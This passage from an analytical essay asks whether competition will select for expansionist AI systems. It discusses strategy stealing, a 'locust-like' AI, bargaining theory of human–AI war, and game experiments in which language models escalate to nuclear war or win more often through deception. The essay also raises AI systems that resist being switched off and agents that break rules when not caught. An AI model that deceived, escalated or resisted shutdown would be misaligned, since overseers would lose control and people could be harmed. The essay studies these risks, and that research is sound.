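P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who puts these probabilities at 80, 60 and 50 percent should think an evolutionary future is at least 24 percent likely. But even without any of the three safeguards, competition may be too weak to override people's choices. Assadi acknowledges that many countries keep policies that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as strict limits on nuclear power. He suspects this freedom is temporary. People are currently much richer than they need to be to survive, and technology changes too fast for selection to take full effect at any one level of technology.

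AI could also end this kind of competition. AI systems need not age or die, and their owners could reset them if their goals drifted. Assadi therefore thinks a civilisation that relied on such systems might keep its values indefinitely, which no dynasty has done.

Some AI safety researchers make the stronger claim that selection will favour selfish AI systems. They call behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. They imagine companies giving AI agents different instructions. An agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught, so they expect the second agent to do better and other companies to copy it. They also expect a system that is hard to switch off to outlast one that is easy to switch off, even if neither wants to survive.

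This is a plausible account of how bad traits could spread without anyone planning it. But the definition is so broad that it covers an AI system that takes over a clerk's job because customers prefer it. That case resembles the spread of farming more than conquest. The argument also depends on rule-breaking usually being an advantage. Courts and customers can punish a company whose agents break the law, though only if they find out.

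### Whether good values are a handicap

Fierce competition need not put people with good values at a disadvantage. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) examines the idea that they can copy any strategy that works for their rivals. The name comes from a proof about certain board games, in which the first player could use any winning strategy available to the second. If the assumption holds, people with good values who control 99 percent of the world's resources should keep about 99 percent of the influence, because they can invest, arm and bargain just as their rivals do. They would differ only in how they eventually use what they gain.

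The historical evidence for this assumption is mixed. French kings copied Britain's ships but did not adopt its parliamentary system, and the Moriori could not fight as their invaders did without breaking Nunuku's Law, which forbade killing.

In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes failures of strategy stealing from ordinary arms races. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so both would gain from an agreement they could trust. Agreement is much harder with a rival whose values make it want the race itself.

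Carlsmith's extreme example is a "locust-like" AI system that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent sooner. A competitor that wanted to use the galaxy for something else would refuse, and might fall behind. The locust-like system would have no reason to agree to a slower race, because it has no other use for the resources it would save.

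He also lists less exotic ways strategy stealing could fail. People with good values may refuse to lie or to use a strategy that causes great suffering. They may have to protect fragile human bodies, or spend resources making sure their successors share their values. They may also stop to think while a less reflective competitor acts.

The success of liberal democracies, which people sometimes cite in response to such worries, is weak evidence. Carlsmith doubts that we can learn much about all possible political systems from a hundred years of history. The largest contests of that century were also few: two world wars and the Cold War. The United States, with the world's largest economy, was on the winning side each time.

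In his own case, he can choose whatever rival values would cause the most trouble, but nobody has shown that AI systems are likely to have them, a weakness he partly concedes. Locusts would also matter less if defenders had the advantage in space. One reader of his transcript put the chance of that at about 80 percent, but this is a guess, because nobody has fought such a war.

Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require limits on competition, at least to keep locust-like systems from gaining power. He finds this frightening because an authority strong enough to enforce such limits could become tyrannical or stop all progress. If Scheidel is right that Europe grew rich because nobody could unify it, ending competition could also leave people much poorer than they would otherwise be.

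### Polities and AI systems compared

The table compares the conditions for selection among polities and among AI systems. The last column gives each difference's likely effect on selection for an expansionist orientation.

| Condition | Polities | AI systems | Effect on selection for expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Neighbours were often about equally warlike | A few companies make the leading models, but users can adapt them | Weaker while most systems share a few designs; stronger if their goals diverge |
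| Fidelity of inheritance | Policies could change with a new ruler | Copies are exact, but companies retrain each new model | Stronger among copies; uncertain between models |
| Speed of copying | Years to centuries | Minutes for a copy; often months for a rival company to catch up | Stronger |
| Who does the selecting | Mostly rivals, through war and imitation | Mostly buyers, developers and governments | Weaker while people can detect and reject power-seeking |
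| Number of competitors | A handful of great powers at a time | A few leading developers, but possibly millions of agents | Stronger only if the agents compete separately |
| Ease of defence | Depended on terrain, walls and weapons | Largely unknown | Uncertain |
| Enforceable agreements | Few, because no authority stood above states | Laws bind developers; AI systems might prove their commitments | Weaker if others can verify compliance |

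Speed is probably the largest difference. The useful custom in the New Guinea example took about 37 generations, or more than 900 years, to spread to most clans. If a generation were six months, the time between model releases, the same change would take less than 19 years. If agents copied their most successful competitors every day, it would take about five weeks.

AI developers already imitate one another quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed similarly on mathematics and programming tests, and let anyone download it. As of late 2026, the best freely downloadable models are Chinese and only some months behind the leaders. But a company that copies a rival's training methods need not copy its goals. As in Schmookler's parable, the evidence that capability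 spreads is stronger than the evidence that a wish to expand spreads.

The difference in who does the selecting could matter even more. At present, people decide which AI systems to build, buy and shut down, so selection is more like dog breeding than war between states. Breeders can remove aggression from a line of dogs if they notice it, but people may miss it in an AI system, because training that rewards answers people believe can also reward convincing falsehoods. If AI systems came to control their own money and computers and to choose their successors, rivals would do more of the selecting and the comparison with polities would be much closer.

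Having more agents doesn't by itself make selection stronger. If a company runs a million identical copies of a model, selection among them cannot change their goals. The copies are more like citizens of one unusually united state than a million rival states. Selection could begin once users gave them different instructions or trained them further for different jobs.

Nobody yet knows whether advanced AI would favour attack or defence. Assadi notes that nuclear weapons give North Korea far more influence than its economy would, since its output is only about a twentieth of South Korea's. A reliable defence against missiles could therefore favour attack, because if only one country had it, that country could use its own nuclear weapons without fear of retaliation and might conquer the rest.

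### Bargaining with a rival that keeps improving

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* takes the bargaining model from research on the causes of war and applies it to AI systems that are about as powerful as humanity and have conflicting goals. In this model, fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so both could do better by agreeing on a division.

Suppose two sides contest 100 units of resources, and a war would destroy 20, leaving 80 for the winner. If both think their chances are even, each expects 40 from a war and should prefer any division that gives it more than that. But if one side thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning and the other thinks its own chance is 70 percent, they expect 48 and 56. These add up to 104, so under any division of the 100 units, at least one side prefers to fight.

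Goldstein thinks disagreements like this are especially likely between people and AI systems, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there have been no earlier wars between them to learn from. The balance of power might also change quickly. A side that expects its rival to grow much stronger has little reason to trust the rival's promises, and may attack while it still can. Some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it feared Russia's growing strength. A compromise that let AI systems improve themselves a little would make the problem worse by shifting power towards them.

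Wars could also be harder to limit. Enemies have often respected boundaries that both sides could recognise, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no territory, cities or civilians for an enemy to spare in return.

None of these causes requires either side to be expansionist, since two sides that wanted only security could still fight. Goldstein therefore recommends changing the conditions of the contest, for example by measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, and perhaps giving AI systems territory or a share in democratic government.

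Bargains between AI systems might be easier than bargains with people if the systems could show one another their code to prove that they will keep a promise. Assadi discusses this idea but is not convinced, because modern AI systems may be no more transparent to themselves than brains are to people. Human inspectors can also be fooled. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write warhead-inspection software that looked trustworthy but could be made to give false results. The winning program could accept an object that contained very little nuclear material.

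AI companies face a milder version of this problem. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

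This is good evidence that competitors can recognise a race they would all prefer to slow, but much weaker evidence that they can slow it, because a public statement isn't binding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei opposed a general pause but proposed laws that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would use regulation to protect the companies it was supposed to restrain. Restraint is also riskier when rivals can imitate quickly. A 90-day wait would do little harm to a company whose nearest rival was two years behind, but the company could lose its lead if the rival were three months behind and not subject to the same law.

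### Language models in games of conflict

Experiments with language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, provide more direct evidence about competition between AI systems. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) comes closest to testing selection. It reports seven tournaments in which pairs of players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if neither did. If only one cooperated, it earned nothing and the other earned 5.

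Each tournament began with 24 players, including language models and simple programs such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. After each of five phases, successful strategies gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them, according to the formula:

new number of copies = old number × (strategy's average score / average for all strategies)²

The program then rounded the results and adjusted them to keep the total constant. A strategy with four copies that scored 20 percent above average would have about six in the next phase (4 × 1.2² = 5.8).

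How well exploitation works in this game depends on how long the players expect to keep meeting. If a match has a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, it lasts about 10 rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players would then earn about 30 points each, while a player that never cooperated would earn only about 14 against tit-for-tat. If the chance of ending is 75 percent, the tit-for-tat players would earn about 4 points each and the player that never cooperated about 5.3. The researchers used both probabilities, as well as 25 percent.

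Google's Gemini models were the most ruthless players. They exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that exploited them. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this hurt their results. In one tournament, Gemini overwhelmed all but one of its rivals, including the OpenAI model. But Anthropic's Claude did better than OpenAI's model in a three-way contest even though it was more forgiving, so ruthlessness was not the only way to succeed. The models were small and have long been superseded, and the researchers ran each tournament only once.

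*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey of earlier experiments, reports that language models generally play something like tit-for-tat in repeated games and rarely betray a partner first. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) found much more aggression in a game that ended as soon as anyone attacked. A player did best by attacking an opponent that did nothing, and worst by doing nothing and being attacked. Mutual peace was better than mutual attack. Four models played 80 games in each version, for a total of 320.

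| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length, no messages | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who knew there would be 10 rounds | 100% |
| Two players who could exchange public messages | 42.5% |

In the basic version, nearly all the wars began in the first round. The rules probably encouraged this, since an attack ended the game and the victim couldn't retaliate. The higher rate of war with three players doesn't necessarily mean that each player became more aggressive. If every player independently had a 41 percent chance of attacking, war would break out in 65 percent of two-player games and 79 percent of three-player games. Messages helped even though promises weren't binding. Chupilkin's results are useful evidence about what starts wars between AI systems, but they don't show whether attackers would outgrow restrained players,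 because no player carried gains into another game.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, did record who won. He had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced their intentions and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the results of the 18 games between different models. In the other three, a model played against itself.

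| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 33% |

In games without a deadline, controlled aggression beat restraint. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, then went further than it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear. GPT-5.2 mostly held back, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate against it. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive and won three-quarters of its games. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. But Gemini, the most erratic player, came last overall and was the only one to deliberately choose all-out nuclear war.

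The sample is small, and the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Under the scoring rules, every game had a winner, even when it ended in all-out nuclear war, whereas a real war of that kind could destroy both states. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, so Payne could not find out how a player willing to compromise would have fared.

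The experiment most like a contest for territory is in *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a four-player board game similar to Risk. Each player had a secret goal of controlling two of the map's four regions, and the first to succeed won. Players could make private deals but did not have to keep them. The researchers gave one player special instructions or restrictions and compared its win rate with that of ordinary AI players from the same 162 starting positions.

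| Change to one player | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% |
| Negotiation with only one partner | 16.7% |
| Harder bargaining | 30.9% |
| More requests for military support | 30.9% |
| Deception when necessary | 32.7% |

A player that could not form alliances did much worse, so success depended heavily on cooperation even in a game of conquest. Deception helped, although players told to deceive still kept 62 percent of their agreements, compared with 71 percent for ordinary players. The deceivers' advantage might shrink if everyone adopted the same tactics, because O'Neill and colleagues tested them against opponents that accepted most offers without bargaining. The game cannot show whether restraint helps, because players had to take territory to win, and one that held its starting position for the whole game would still have lost.
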